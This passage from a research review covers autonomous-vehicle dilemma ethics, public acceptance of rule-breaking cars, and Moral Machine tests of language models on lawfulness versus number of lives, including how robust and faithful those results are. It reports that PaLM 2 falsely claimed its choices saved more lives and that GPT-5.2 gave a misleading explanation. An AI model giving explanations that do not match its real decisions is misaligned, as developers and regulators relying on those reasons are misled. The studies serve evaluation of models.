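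But as *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) summarises the findings, respondents preferred not to travel in a car that would sacrifice them, opposed laws that would require it to, and said such laws would make them less willing to buy an automated vehicle.

These answers are consistent, since a person can think a policy is right without wanting to bear the risk it imposes. But they create a problem for regulators. If automated vehicles are safer than human drivers in ordinary traffic, a law that saves a few more pedestrians in rare dilemmas could increase deaths overall by discouraging people from using the vehicles. However, the answers concern hypothetical purchases, and people who use driverless taxis may never think about how the software would resolve a dilemma.

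### Do people accept cars that break traffic rules?

There is less evidence on this question, and some of it comes from complaints. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 public comments to the California Public Utilities Commission about letting driverless cars charge fares in San Francisco. Commenters described cars that ran red lights and stop signs, failed to yield to people on crossings, or parked where only buses may stop. One person reported seeing a car go round a fire engine and then park in a bus stop, although the road ahead was clear.

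Other commenters complained about excessive caution. They described cars that stopped without reason in the middle of an intersection, or stopped far behind the stop line and stayed there. Some who objected to blocked traffic also mentioned emergency vehicles. A car that waited indefinitely behind a delivery van might therefore annoy the public as much as one that crossed the centre line to pass it.

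It's hard to tell from this study how common each complaint was. Nordhoff's software found 76 sentences about dangerous encounters with the cars but none about illegal driving, even though several of the quoted comments plainly describe it. The software counted a sentence only if it contained at least two terms from a fixed list, so it could easily miss a sentence like "I encountered a Cruise car that ran a stop sign". The commenters had also chosen to write in, so they may have felt more strongly than other residents.

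The complaints about illegal driving that Nordhoff quotes show that some people resent violations that seem pointless or dangerous. None of the complaints involves a car breaking a rule to protect someone, so the same people might still approve of a car that crossed a lane line to avoid a fallen cyclist.

In *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), Meder and colleagues told participants about a car that suddenly encounters a pedestrian in the road, and asked how morally acceptable it would be to stay in the lane or swerve. Participants found staying in the lane more acceptable for an automated vehicle than for a human driver. They were also more likely to say that an automated vehicle should never swerve.

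The Moral Machine, by contrast, found almost no preference for staying on course, possibly because its visitors knew exactly who would die, whereas Meder and colleagues studied decisions under risk and uncertainty. People may accept a swerve when its result is certain but distrust a computer to predict that result. This would fit the forecasting argument for strict compliance. But staying in a lane is not quite the same as obeying the law, because swerving is sometimes legal.

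Neither the respondents to the British law commissions' consultation nor the specialists whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed represent the general public. A better test would describe the delivery van and the fallen cyclist to a representative sample and ask about the car's conduct separately from the victim's.

### Should majority preferences decide?

Some researchers have tried to turn public preferences directly into decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) tested such a method on 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine users, whom it treated as voters.

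But a majority can be wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that people may base their choices on personal desires and prejudices rather than on values such as equality and justice, and that a car designed around those choices would inherit the bias. Users of the Moral Machine, for example, tended to spare executives over homeless people, but few would conclude that a car should do the same. Likewise, a majority preference for sparing lawful pedestrians doesn't prove that someone who crosses on red deserves less protection, and the duty of care covers both.

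*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* reports Awad's reply that the experiment was meant only to describe people's preferences. Awad and colleagues write in their own paper that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". But they argue that policymakers still need to know them, because people won't buy automated vehicles or tolerate them on the roads if they find the ethical rules unacceptable. For instance, a government that bans distinctions by age, as the German ethics code does, should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to spare an older person, and should be ready to explain the ban.

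This is a reasonable defence of collecting the data. But parts of the paper go beyond description, and critics have some reason to read them as a proposal. It calls the three strongest preferences, for sparing humans, more lives and the young, possible "building blocks" for machine ethics. It also expresses the hope that communities will decide what is right and ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

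Another objection is that the experiment may not have captured what most people want. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people appeared to want cars to value lives unequally only because the Moral Machine made them choose between two groups. Visitors had no way to say that a person's sex, age or wealth should not count.

Respondents also could not say that the crossing signal should not count. Those who ignored it would still have brought the average preference closer to zero, so the preference for lawful pedestrians is probably not caused only by the forced choice. But some people who used the signal to break a tie might object to a car programmed to do the same.

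The sample was also unrepresentative. About 70 per cent of those who gave their details were men, and most were university-educated and in their twenties or thirties. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the national population, the main preferences barely changed. This is reassuring, although the reweighting assumes that, for example, the older women who visited the website think like those who didn't. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word, and hope governments will hold inclusive public consultations.

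For the British Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), researchers gave members of the public time to learn about the subject, hear different views and discuss trade-offs before forming an opinion. The project examined how people understand the "careful and competent" driving standard, but researchers could use the same method to ask when a car should be allowed to break a traffic rule.

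## How do language models weigh lawful conduct against the number of lives?

Since 2023, researchers have given Moral Machine scenarios to language models and compared their answers with those of the website's human visitors. Most of these tests vary whether pedestrians are crossing legally and how many people are at risk. As in the original experiment, "lawfulness" refers to the conduct of the people the car might hit, not to the car's driving.

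### The first test, in 2023

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Each model answered 50,000 randomly generated text scenarios, except GPT-4, which answered 10,000 because of its cost. In one scenario, a car with failed brakes can continue ahead and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are "flouting the law by crossing on the red signal", or swerve into a concrete barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside the car. The model had to choose which case was "better for autonomous driving".

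GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a clear answer in about 95 per cent of scenarios, PaLM 2 in nearly all of them and Llama 2 in about 80 per cent. A larger version of Llama 2 almost never gave one, so Takemoto left it out.

Takemoto then calculated AMCEs from the valid answers, as Awad and colleagues had done for people. A negative AMCE means that a model tends to reverse the usual preference, for example by sparing the smaller group. GPT-4 most strongly preferred humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and lawful pedestrians over unlawful ones, and all three preferences were stronger than people's. GPT-3.5 also strongly favoured larger groups, but lawfulness had much less effect on its choices. Llama 2 slightly favoured unlawful pedestrians, and PaLM 2 slightly favoured smaller groups.

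PaLM 2's explanations didn't match its choices. When Takemoto asked why it had saved the smaller group, it often falsely answered that this would result in fewer deaths. Someone who read only the explanations would have thought PaLM 2 prioritised saving lives.

### Lawfulness and numbers in 52 models

These four models are now old, but later studies use the same method. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) extended the test to 52 models, including several versions of the same products. Each model answered between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios. The table gives rounded AMCEs from the study's discussion of each family, and a dash marks a missing value. The values for humans are ranges because the paper rounds them inconsistently.

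| | Lawful over unlawful | More lives over fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 0.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 to January 2024 | About 0 | Strong in June 2023 |
| GPT-4 | 0.6 | Above 0.9 |
| GPT-4o, most versions | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
| Gemini | – | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Llama | – | 0.2 to 0.9, but −0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B |
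| Gemma | About 0 | – |

GPT-4o's value of 0.8 means that it spared the lawful group in about 90 per cent of pairs, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for people. GPT-4 spared the larger group in more than 95 per cent of pairs, compared with 80 to 85 per cent for people. Google's Gemma models, which anyone can download, were close to neutral on lawfulness.

The table may understate how strongly the models favour larger groups compared with people. In the chart from the 2023 study, Takemoto's human benchmark for numbers was the preference for a group with four extra members, the largest difference in the experiment. If the later study did the same, that would explain why its human value is higher than the 0.40 to 0.60 that Awad and colleagues found in most countries. GPT-4o's close match with people on numbers would then partly reflect the choice of benchmark.

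People and GPT-4 both have a stronger preference for saving more lives than for saving lawful pedestrians, while GPT-4o has a stronger preference for saving lawful pedestrians. The human and GPT-4o results don't show how many unlawful pedestrians either would sacrifice to save one lawful pedestrian, because the two groups are the same size in most scenarios.

Suppose a model spares the larger group in 85 per cent of pairs, which gives an AMCE of 0.7, and the larger group is crossing illegally in a quarter of all pairs. The model might spare the larger group 85 per cent of the time whether or not that group is crossing illegally, which would mean that illegal crossing makes no difference when more lives are at stake. Or it might spare the larger group only 40 per cent of the time when that group is crossing illegally and always in the other three-quarters of pairs (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85),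 which would mean that illegal crossing usually outweighs the extra lives.

A direct test would ask models to choose between sparing one lawful pedestrian and sparing two unlawful ones, then three, then five, with everything else the same. Researchers could also look for the answer in the model responses that bin Ahmad and Takemoto published.

### What an update can change

GPT-3.5's lawfulness value fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about 0 in the versions from June onwards. The March version spared lawful pedestrians in about 85 per cent of pairs, while the later ones spared them in about half. A developer who tested the March version and then installed an update would have had a system with the same name that, on average, no longer favoured pedestrians who obeyed the crossing signal.

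The updates changed other preferences too. By January 2024, GPT-3.5's preference for sparing women had fallen from 0.5 to 0.2, which was closer to the human value of 0.1. But its preference for sparing humans over pets had fallen from 0.7 to 0.2, further from the human value of about 0.6.

Other product lines changed by different amounts. GPT-4 barely changed between March 2023 and January 2024. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with a value of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to human preferences than Claude 3 Sonnet, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was further from them than Claude 3 Haiku.

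A developer who used a language model to set a car's priorities would therefore have to keep to one version, and repeat the tests before adopting another. Monitoring cars on the road, as the new UN regulation requires, would be unlikely to reveal a change like the one in GPT-3.5, because unavoidable collisions are so rare that a fleet might drive for years before anyone noticed it.

### Do larger models choose more like people?

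*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, which Takemoto published in January 2026, covers 75 configurations of language models. Their sizes range from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. For each configuration, Takemoto combined the differences between the model's nine AMCEs and the human ones into a single distance:

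D = √[(model₁ − human₁)² + … + (model₉ − human₉)²]

The distance is proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so it is about 21 per cent smaller for a model ten times as large. Halving it takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explains about half of the variation between models, and small models vary more than large ones. The sizes of proprietary models are estimates because their developers don't publish them.

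Newer models' judgements were no closer to people's than older models' were once Takemoto controlled for model size. However, 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so the study could easily have missed a gradual improvement.

The paper analyses the trend only for the combined distance, which can shrink while one preference moves further from the human value. Suppose the human values are 0.35 for lawfulness and 0.65 for numbers, a small model scores 0 and −0.3, and a large model scores 0.8 and 0.7. On these two features alone, the small model's distance is √(0.35² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.01 and the large model's is √(0.45² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.45. The large model is closer overall, but its error on lawfulness is larger, at 0.45 compared with 0.35.

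The 52-model study gives some reason to think this happens. The Llama model that favoured smaller groups had only 8 billion parameters, and larger Llama models generally had more human-like preferences. GPT-4o weighed the number of lives much as people do but favoured lawful pedestrians far more than people do. Larger models may therefore be less likely to prefer saving fewer lives, but still favour lawful pedestrians too strongly. These examples are only suggestive, because models from different companies also differ in their training. Takemoto has published the nine values for every configuration, so researchers can check separately how the preferences for lawfulness and for numbers change with model size.

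Errors of the same size in opposite directions also add equally to the distance. Against a human value of 0.35 for lawfulness, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was 0.35 too high and nearly always saved the lawful group, while its successors were 0.35 too low and showed no preference.

### Does reasoning change the answer?

In Takemoto's 2026 study, models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer were closer to people than other models of the same size. The estimated reduction in distance is about 30 per cent for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20 per cent for one with 10 billion and 9 per cent for one with 100 billion, and it disappears by about 550 billion.

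A more recent test also found a modest effect in large models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 moral dilemmas to five models available in April 2026, with reasoning switched on and off. Fifteen of the dilemmas were variants of the trolley problem, including one about an automated vehicle. The others covered subjects such as loyalty, fairness and medical triage. Each model answered every dilemma three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

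| Model | Verdicts that changed with reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% |

Claude's stability may partly reflect how little it reasoned. It produced an average of 33 tokens, or fragments of text, before answering, while Qwen produced 2,639. This explanation works less well for Gemini, which was just as stable but produced 532 tokens.

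Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 dilemmas. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed, rising to 6.7 with reasoning. Madur warns that this increase is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests in the study.

Madur also asked the models to name the ethical view behind each answer. Gemini 3 Flash chose "utilitarian" about 59 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-5.5 chose "deontological" in 41 to 45 per cent of its answers. These labels are a weak guide to what a model will choose, because switching on reasoning changed the named view more often than the verdict in all five models. GPT-5.5's use of "deontological" is therefore not good evidence that it gives more weight to traffic law. The test doesn't measure lawfulness, so it can't show whether these models still favour lawful pedestrians as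 strongly as GPT-4o did.

### Other languages and other ways of asking

Takemoto's tests used English. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated short Moral Machine scenarios into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models. They tested six features, including the number of lives but not lawfulness. Each question listed two groups, such as a boy and an elderly man. The researchers began the model's answer by saying, in effect, that the car should save one of them, which made it harder for the model to avoid a choice. They asked every question with the groups in both orders.

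The seven Llama models spared the larger group in 74 to 83 per cent of cases, which corresponds to AMCEs of about 0.47 to 0.66, close to the human range. Jin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B spared the larger group 78 per cent of the time but, surprisingly, its value of −0.3 in the 52-model study means that it did so in only about 35 per cent of pairs. The two studies used different wording and languages, and either difference could explain the reversal.

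Jin and colleagues combined each model's differences from human preferences on all six features into a single distance, with a maximum of about 2.45. Llama 3.1 70B was closest to people at 0.55, and GPT-4o Mini was furthest away at 1.45. GPT-4o Mini tended to make all-or-nothing choices. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while people sometimes spared the pets.

Larger models were not consistently closer to people in this study:

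| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.75 (8 billion parameters) | 0.55 (70 billion) |
| Llama 3 | 0.57 (8 billion) | 0.56 (70 billion) |
| Llama 2 | 0.83 (7 billion) | 0.91 (70 billion) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.96 (2 billion) | 1.17 (27 billion) |
| Qwen 2 | 0.77 (7 billion) | 1.20 (72 billion) |

This suggests that the benefit of model size depends on which features researchers test and how they ask the question. It doesn't refute Takemoto's trend, which covers far more models and all nine features.

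The same model's preferences could also be closer to people's in one language than in another. Llama 3.1 70B's distance from human preferences was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. The models weren't systematically worse in languages with fewer speakers. The priorities of a car that used a language model could therefore depend on the language of its instructions.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) included lawfulness in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*. They gave 6,500 scenarios to 12 models in the ten languages of the original website. They told each model that it was a self-driving car and had to answer only "1" or "2". They excluded five of the models, including all three versions of Llama 2, for refusing or giving too many unusable answers.

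Some of the remaining models favoured lawful pedestrians but not larger groups. Gemini 1.0 Pro preferred to save people crossing legally but had no significant preference about numbers. GPT-3.5 also favoured lawful pedestrians, most strongly in Spanish, but tended to save the smaller group. In June 2023, Takemoto had found that GPT-3.5 strongly preferred larger groups and had almost no preference for lawful pedestrians. Vida and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the instructions caused the difference on numbers. Takemoto asked which case was better for autonomous driving, while Vida and colleagues gave the model no standard to apply.

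Llama 3 70B's answers favoured saving smaller groups over larger ones, pets over humans and people of lower status over those of higher status. These answers reverse so many common human preferences that the model may have misunderstood the task and picked the number of the group it meant to save, when that number stood for running the group over. Alternatively, the model may really have had these preferences.

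### Why are the models' preferences so strong?

Many of the models favour larger groups and lawful pedestrians, as people do, but more consistently. The same is true of some other features. For example, GPT-4's preference for pedestrians over passengers was 0.5, compared with 0.1 for people. Age is an exception, with GPT-4o's preference for younger people at 0.2, compared with about 0.5 for humans.

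Takemoto suggested in 2023 that training often rewards models for confident predictions, which could make their choices more extreme. *Dropouts in Confidence* (2025) provides some evidence for this. In that experiment, randomly disabling parts of each model's network while it answered made the models less certain about their choices in Moral Machine scenarios and brought those choices significantly closer to people's. Most of the added uncertainty came from disagreement between answers produced with different parts disabled.

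However, this doesn't show that the models were weighing lives and lawfulness more wisely. Human averages are moderate, so almost anything that makes an extreme model less consistent will bring it closer to them. If random errors reduced GPT-4's values by a third, its value for lawfulness would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 and its value for the number of lives from 0.9 to 0.6. Both would then almost exactly match the human values, even though the model's ethical judgement hadn't improved.

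Takemoto also suggested that models learn mostly from Western text and exaggerate Western values. This is plausible for the number of lives, because the human preference for saving more people tends to be stronger in more individualistic countries. It is less convincing for lawfulness, because the human preference for sparing lawful pedestrians is no stronger in Western countries than elsewhere.

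Part of the difference may come from comparing a single model with the average of a crowd whose members disagree. GPT-4o is more rigid than the average of all visitors to the Moral Machine, but it may be no more rigid than many individual visitors.

It isn't obvious that a car should match the human average. If it did so by choosing at random, it would spare the lawful pedestrian in about two out of three identical crashes and the unlawful pedestrian in the rest. A car with consistent priorities would at least treat similar cases alike, and a regulator could examine those priorities in advance. GPT-4o's strong preference for lawful pedestrians is therefore a problem mainly if that priority is wrong, and its distance from the human average doesn't show whether it is.

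## How far can these tests of language models be trusted?

GPT-4o's strong preference for lawful pedestrians matters to a developer only if it is a stable feature of the model. It might instead depend on how researchers worded the question. Even a stable preference might be a poor guide to what the model would do in cases the tests don't cover.

### Changing the labels

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's 2023 test on the small version of Llama 2 and got almost identical preferences. They then changed only how the prompt presented the two options. When they labelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", Llama 2 nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

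A model that always picks the same label isn't responding to the people in the scenario, so its AMCEs ought to be zero. Oh and Demberg traced the nonzero values to the program that generated the scenarios, which had put the larger group in Case 1 about three times as often as in Case 2. A model that always chose Case 1 would seem to have a strong preference about group size, with an AMCE of about 0.5 in one direction (0.75 − 0.25), and one that always chose Case 2 would seem to have an equally strong preference in the other. The program had distributed species, age, sex, fitness and social status just as unevenly.

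The lawfulness results don't have this fault. Case 1 contained 6,298 unlawful groups and 6,290 lawful ones, and Case 2 was nearly as even. Always choosing one label would therefore give a lawfulness value close to zero, so the fault can't explain why GPT-4 favoured lawful pedestrians. But choosing by label could hide a preference. If a model did so in half of its answers, its lawfulness value would be about half as large. The values near zero for Google's Gemma models might therefore mean that the crossing signal didn't affect their choices, or that they often chose by label.

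Oh and Demberg then balanced the scenarios and tested eight models. One version of OLMo, an open model, chose Case 2 in 99 per cent of its answers. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B depended less on the case label and had clearer preferences, although GPT-4 still chose Case 2 nearly twice as often as Case 1. Many of these preferences differed substantially from those Takemoto had reported.

### Which preferences survive a change of wording?

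Next, they gave four open models 16 versions of each balanced scenario. Some versions swapped the options or separated the parts of the prompt with different symbols. Others asked which case was better "for you" rather than for autonomous driving, or told the model never to start its response with "I". Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions in 12.6 per cent of scenarios, and the three smaller models did so in 1.3 per cent or less.

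This is a strict standard. If each of the 15 new versions independently had an 80 per cent chance of matching the original answer, all 16 would match only 3.5 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁵). The researchers also left some randomness in the models' answers, so a few would probably have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

The results for individual features are more informative. For each of six features, Oh and Demberg selected about 1,000 scenarios and compared answers to three prompts at a time: the original, a reworded version, and the same rewording with (A) and (B) as labels. The table shows how often the three answers were not all the same, averaged over seven rewordings.

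| Feature | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% | 36% | 56% |
| Number of lives | 22% | 30% | 45% |
| Social status | 45% | 47% | 59% |
| Fitness | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Age | 59% | 56% | 54% |
| Sex | 70% | 66% | 67% |

Three random choices between two options will include a mismatch 75 per cent of the time. A mismatch rate near 75 per cent is therefore a better sign that a model can't distinguish the groups than the rate near 50 per cent that Oh and Demberg use. By the 75 per cent benchmark, the models' choices between men and women were close to random, while Llama 3.1 70B's preferences about species and numbers were fairly robust. Nearly half of its changed answers on numbers came from one unusual format that listed Case 2 before Case 1. The other six rewordings changed about 14 per cent of its answers on average.

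Instability isn't always a defect. If a model has no reason to prefer a man to a woman, a trivial change can easily change its choice, and the German ethics code would forbid a car to have such a preference anyway. But a small AMCE for sex or fitness doesn't show that the model values one group over another.

This breakdown omits lawfulness because the scenarios vary it alongside the six main features instead of testing it alone. Oh and Demberg chart its AMCE under the different wordings but don't report how often answers changed. They also didn't try the rewordings on GPT-4, so their results don't show whether it would still prefer lawful pedestrians under new labels.

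They also checked whether the models had misunderstood the task. In a new set of scenarios, one option killed a group and the other spared it, so no values conflicted. Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare the group 99 per cent of the time with the "Case" labels and 94 per cent with letters. Llama 2 averaged 90 per cent with the "Case" labels but 51 per cent with letters, about the same as guessing.

The larger model could evidently follow the instructions, so it had trouble only when values conflicted. Oh and Demberg conclude that current models aren't capable of complex moral reasoning and should ideally decline to choose. Their conclusion goes further than the evidence, because people's close decisions are unstable too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that the order and wording of scenarios also shift human moral judgements.

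Takemoto's 2026 study of model size, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, doesn't answer the objection, because all 75 configurations received identical prompts. Takemoto cites Oh and Demberg's work as a limitation and expects the direction of the trend to hold under other prompts, but doesn't test this. Larger models did cluster more tightly around the trend, which Takemoto treats as a sign of reliability. However, this result comes from comparing different models on the same prompt. The models could all lie close to the trend and still change their answers if the labels changed. Repeating the test on some of the 75 configurations with the options swapped and relabelled would show whether they do.

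Other studies had mixed results. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), four models' verdicts were fairly stable when superficial details of a story changed, but often changed when the point of view did. Changing how the question asked for an answer caused the most reversals. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive a transplant. Swapping the patients' positions changed some individual choices but had no clear effect on how the models prioritised patients' characteristics. A model's average preferences can therefore be more stable than its individual answers. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers comparing models, but less so for passengers, because a car in an emergency would act on a single answer.

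### Do the models' reasons match their choices?

A model's explanations can mislead developers who use them to check its priorities. PaLM 2, for example, falsely claimed that sparing the smaller group meant fewer deaths. Takemoto had isolated the effect of group size by using scenarios in which everyone was a pedestrian, crossing signals played no part and the car did not swerve.

PaLM 2 may have given its real reason but chosen wrongly because it misread which group would die. But it often gave the same reason after sparing the less fit of two groups of equal size, where neither choice could reduce the number of deaths. The explanation therefore looks more like a stock answer than an account of how the model decided.

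Explanations from newer models are more useful, but still not very useful for driving dilemmas. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps other models predict its behaviour. Explanations improved the predictions, but the measured gain on Moral Machine scenarios was only 6.0 per cent, the lowest for any dataset. The gain on medical data about diabetes was 42.8 per cent. About 7 per cent of explanations from leading models misled every predictor, as did about 15 per cent of those from two very small models.

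In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation. It had to choose between inaction, which would kill four men, and action, which would kill four women. It chose inaction and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would not take active measures. An engineer who believed this would expect the model to stay on course whenever the numbers were equal. The predictors that relied on the explanation all got GPT-5.2's behaviour wrong.

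In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem. A language model then sorted the answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying abstract principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent for people.

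The models' reasons broadly matched their choices, with an association of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match. But some models, including Llama 4 Scout, used the language of universal principles to defend choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of Kohlberg's lower stages. The mismatch was smallest in large models trained to reason. Some of the mismatch may come from the method, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices. A driver who stops at a red light from fear of a fine makes the same choice as one who stops out of respect for other people.

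Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply to the sceptics that poor tests understate what models can do. They looked at a benchmark that scores models' analyses of dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers. Three leading models had scored 68 to 72 per cent on their open-ended analyses, but when asked to write the checklists themselves, they covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. A one-word answer to a Moral Machine scenario probably understates a model's knowledge even more.

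However, listing the considerations is easier than weighing them. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, yet it favoured larger groups in one Moral Machine study and smaller groups in another. It can presumably list the number of deaths as a consideration, but a developer can't predict from that which group it would spare.

### Consistency and combined factors

A model could also contradict itself while applying a single ethical view. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this in *Incoherent by Design?* with three fairly small models and four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia keeps asking for her dead husband, and her child says he is at the shop. For each scenario, the researchers wrote three prompts that appealed to duty, three to outcomes and three to good character. They translated the models' answers into formal logic and looked for contradictions.

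In the dementia scenario, 7 of the 9 pairs of answers to the duty prompts conflicted (78 per cent), but 9 pairs is a small sample. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for the duty prompts and 7 of 36 for the outcome prompts.

The duty prompts also differed in more than wording. One stressed the duty to tell the truth and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person from harm, so a thoughtful person might answer them differently. The same problem would arise with the fallen cyclist, where the duty to obey the traffic code can conflict with the duty of care.

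AMCEs measure lawfulness and numbers separately, but a crash can involve both, which raises another question about consistency. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model's judgement of a combination follows from its judgements of the parts. The researchers asked ten leading models which of two people was morally better, in 29,134 comparisons. They first described each person by a single good or bad act and used the answers to give each act a rating like a chess player's. They then described each person by two acts and rated the combinations in the same way.

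The sum of the two separate ratings explained 73 per cent of the variation in the combined ratings, but all ten models gave extra weight to extreme acts. They ranked people with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above people with two minor virtues, although the separate ratings added up to nearly the same total. The average advantage was 35 points, which means winning about 55 per cent of comparisons under the standard chess rating formula.

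This is fairly encouraging for predicting complicated choices from simple ones. However, Zhang and colleagues studied judgements of character, not collisions, and they could add the ratings only because every act was rated on the same scale. The AMCEs for lawfulness and numbers can't simply be added or compared.

### How many unlawful pedestrians for one lawful one?

An exchange rate is the amount of one thing that an agent will give up for one unit of another. In an example from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), an agent with an environmental rate of two is indifferent between keeping two tokens and delivering one unit of environmental benefit. For a car with failed brakes, the useful rate is the number of people crossing illegally at which a model is indifferent between saving them and saving one person crossing legally.

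Two AMCEs are not enough to determine this rate. Suppose two models, X and Y, each judge 180 pairs of groups. As in the Moral Machine, few pairs require a choice between saving the lawful group and saving the larger one.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, one group lawful | 80 | Spares the lawful group in 60 | Spares the lawful group in 70 |
| Same legal status, one group larger | 80 | Spares the larger group in 75 | Spares the larger group in 65 |
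| Larger group lawful, smaller group unlawful | 10 | Spares the larger group in all 10 | Spares the larger group in all 10 |
| Larger group unlawful, smaller group lawful | 10 | Spares the **lawful** group in all 10 | Spares the **larger** group in all 10 |

The two groups differ in lawfulness in 100 of the pairs. X spares the lawful group in 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 of them, and Y in 70 + 10 + 0 = 80, so both have an AMCE of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The groups also differ in size in 100 pairs. X spares the larger group in 75 + 10 + 0 = 85 of them, and Y in 65 + 10 + 10 = 85, so both have an AMCE of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70.

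Models X and Y score the same on these two measures. But if five people were crossing on red and one person on green, X would save the one and Y would save the five. The averages don't show this difference because the ten crossed pairs, in which the two priorities conflict, are only a tenth of the pairs used to calculate each AMCE.

A direct test would ask the model whether to save one adult crossing on green in one lane or one to ten adults crossing on red in the other. Each side would be in the car's path half the time, so that any tendency to stay on course cancels out. Researchers would present the options in both orders and with several sets of labels, and record how often the model saves the lawful pedestrian as the number of people crossing on red increases.

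If the model saved one lawful pedestrian in 95 per cent of cases against one unlawful pedestrian, 60 per cent against three and 40 per cent against four, the exchange rate would be about 3.5 unlawful pedestrians to one lawful one. If the share stayed near 100 per cent even against ten, the model would be treating lawfulness as the higher aim in a strict ranking, where a lower aim counts only when the higher ones are tied. The rate might not hold for larger groups, so the researchers should also test two lawful pedestrians against seven unlawful ones.

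The same test could separate the pedestrians' conduct from the car's. In half of the scenarios, a solid line between the lanes would make it illegal to swerve, and in the other half a broken line would allow the car to cross. Ten group sizes, two starting lanes, two orders, five sets of labels and two kinds of line would make 400 different prompts. Asking each one ten times would require 4,000 answers, compared with the 10,000 scenarios that each standard model answered in Takemoto's 2026 study.

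### What a forced choice leaves out

Even a reliable exchange rate would apply only to an artificial situation. A car in a Moral Machine scenario can't slow down, sound its horn or scrape along a barrier to lose speed, and the description specifies exactly who will die. Suppose instead that staying on course gives an unlawful pedestrian a 90 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives a lawful pedestrian a 5 per cent chance. A model that always saved the lawful pedestrian when either choice meant certain death for one of them might still swerve here, and its AMCE can't be used to predict whether it would.

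The simplification helps researchers see whom a system prioritises. If the brakes worked, almost any sensible system would brake, and the test would reveal nothing about its priorities. Researchers should not treat the result as a forecast of driving, which they can study better in a simulator.

The scoring also discards some potentially important answers. Oh and Demberg found that the larger Llama 2, which Takemoto left out, usually replied that it could not choose between the two cases. They regard this as a good response, and it may be for an adviser, but a car that made no choice would continue in its lane, which has the same effect as deciding to stay on course.

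People who dislike both options in a dilemma often look for a third. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied how language models handle such alternatives, using 307 dilemmas drawn from film plots and from risky situations that an AI system might face. They added two alternatives to each dilemma, one a compromise that kept something from both sides and the other a reframing of the problem, for example by bringing in someone left out of the original.

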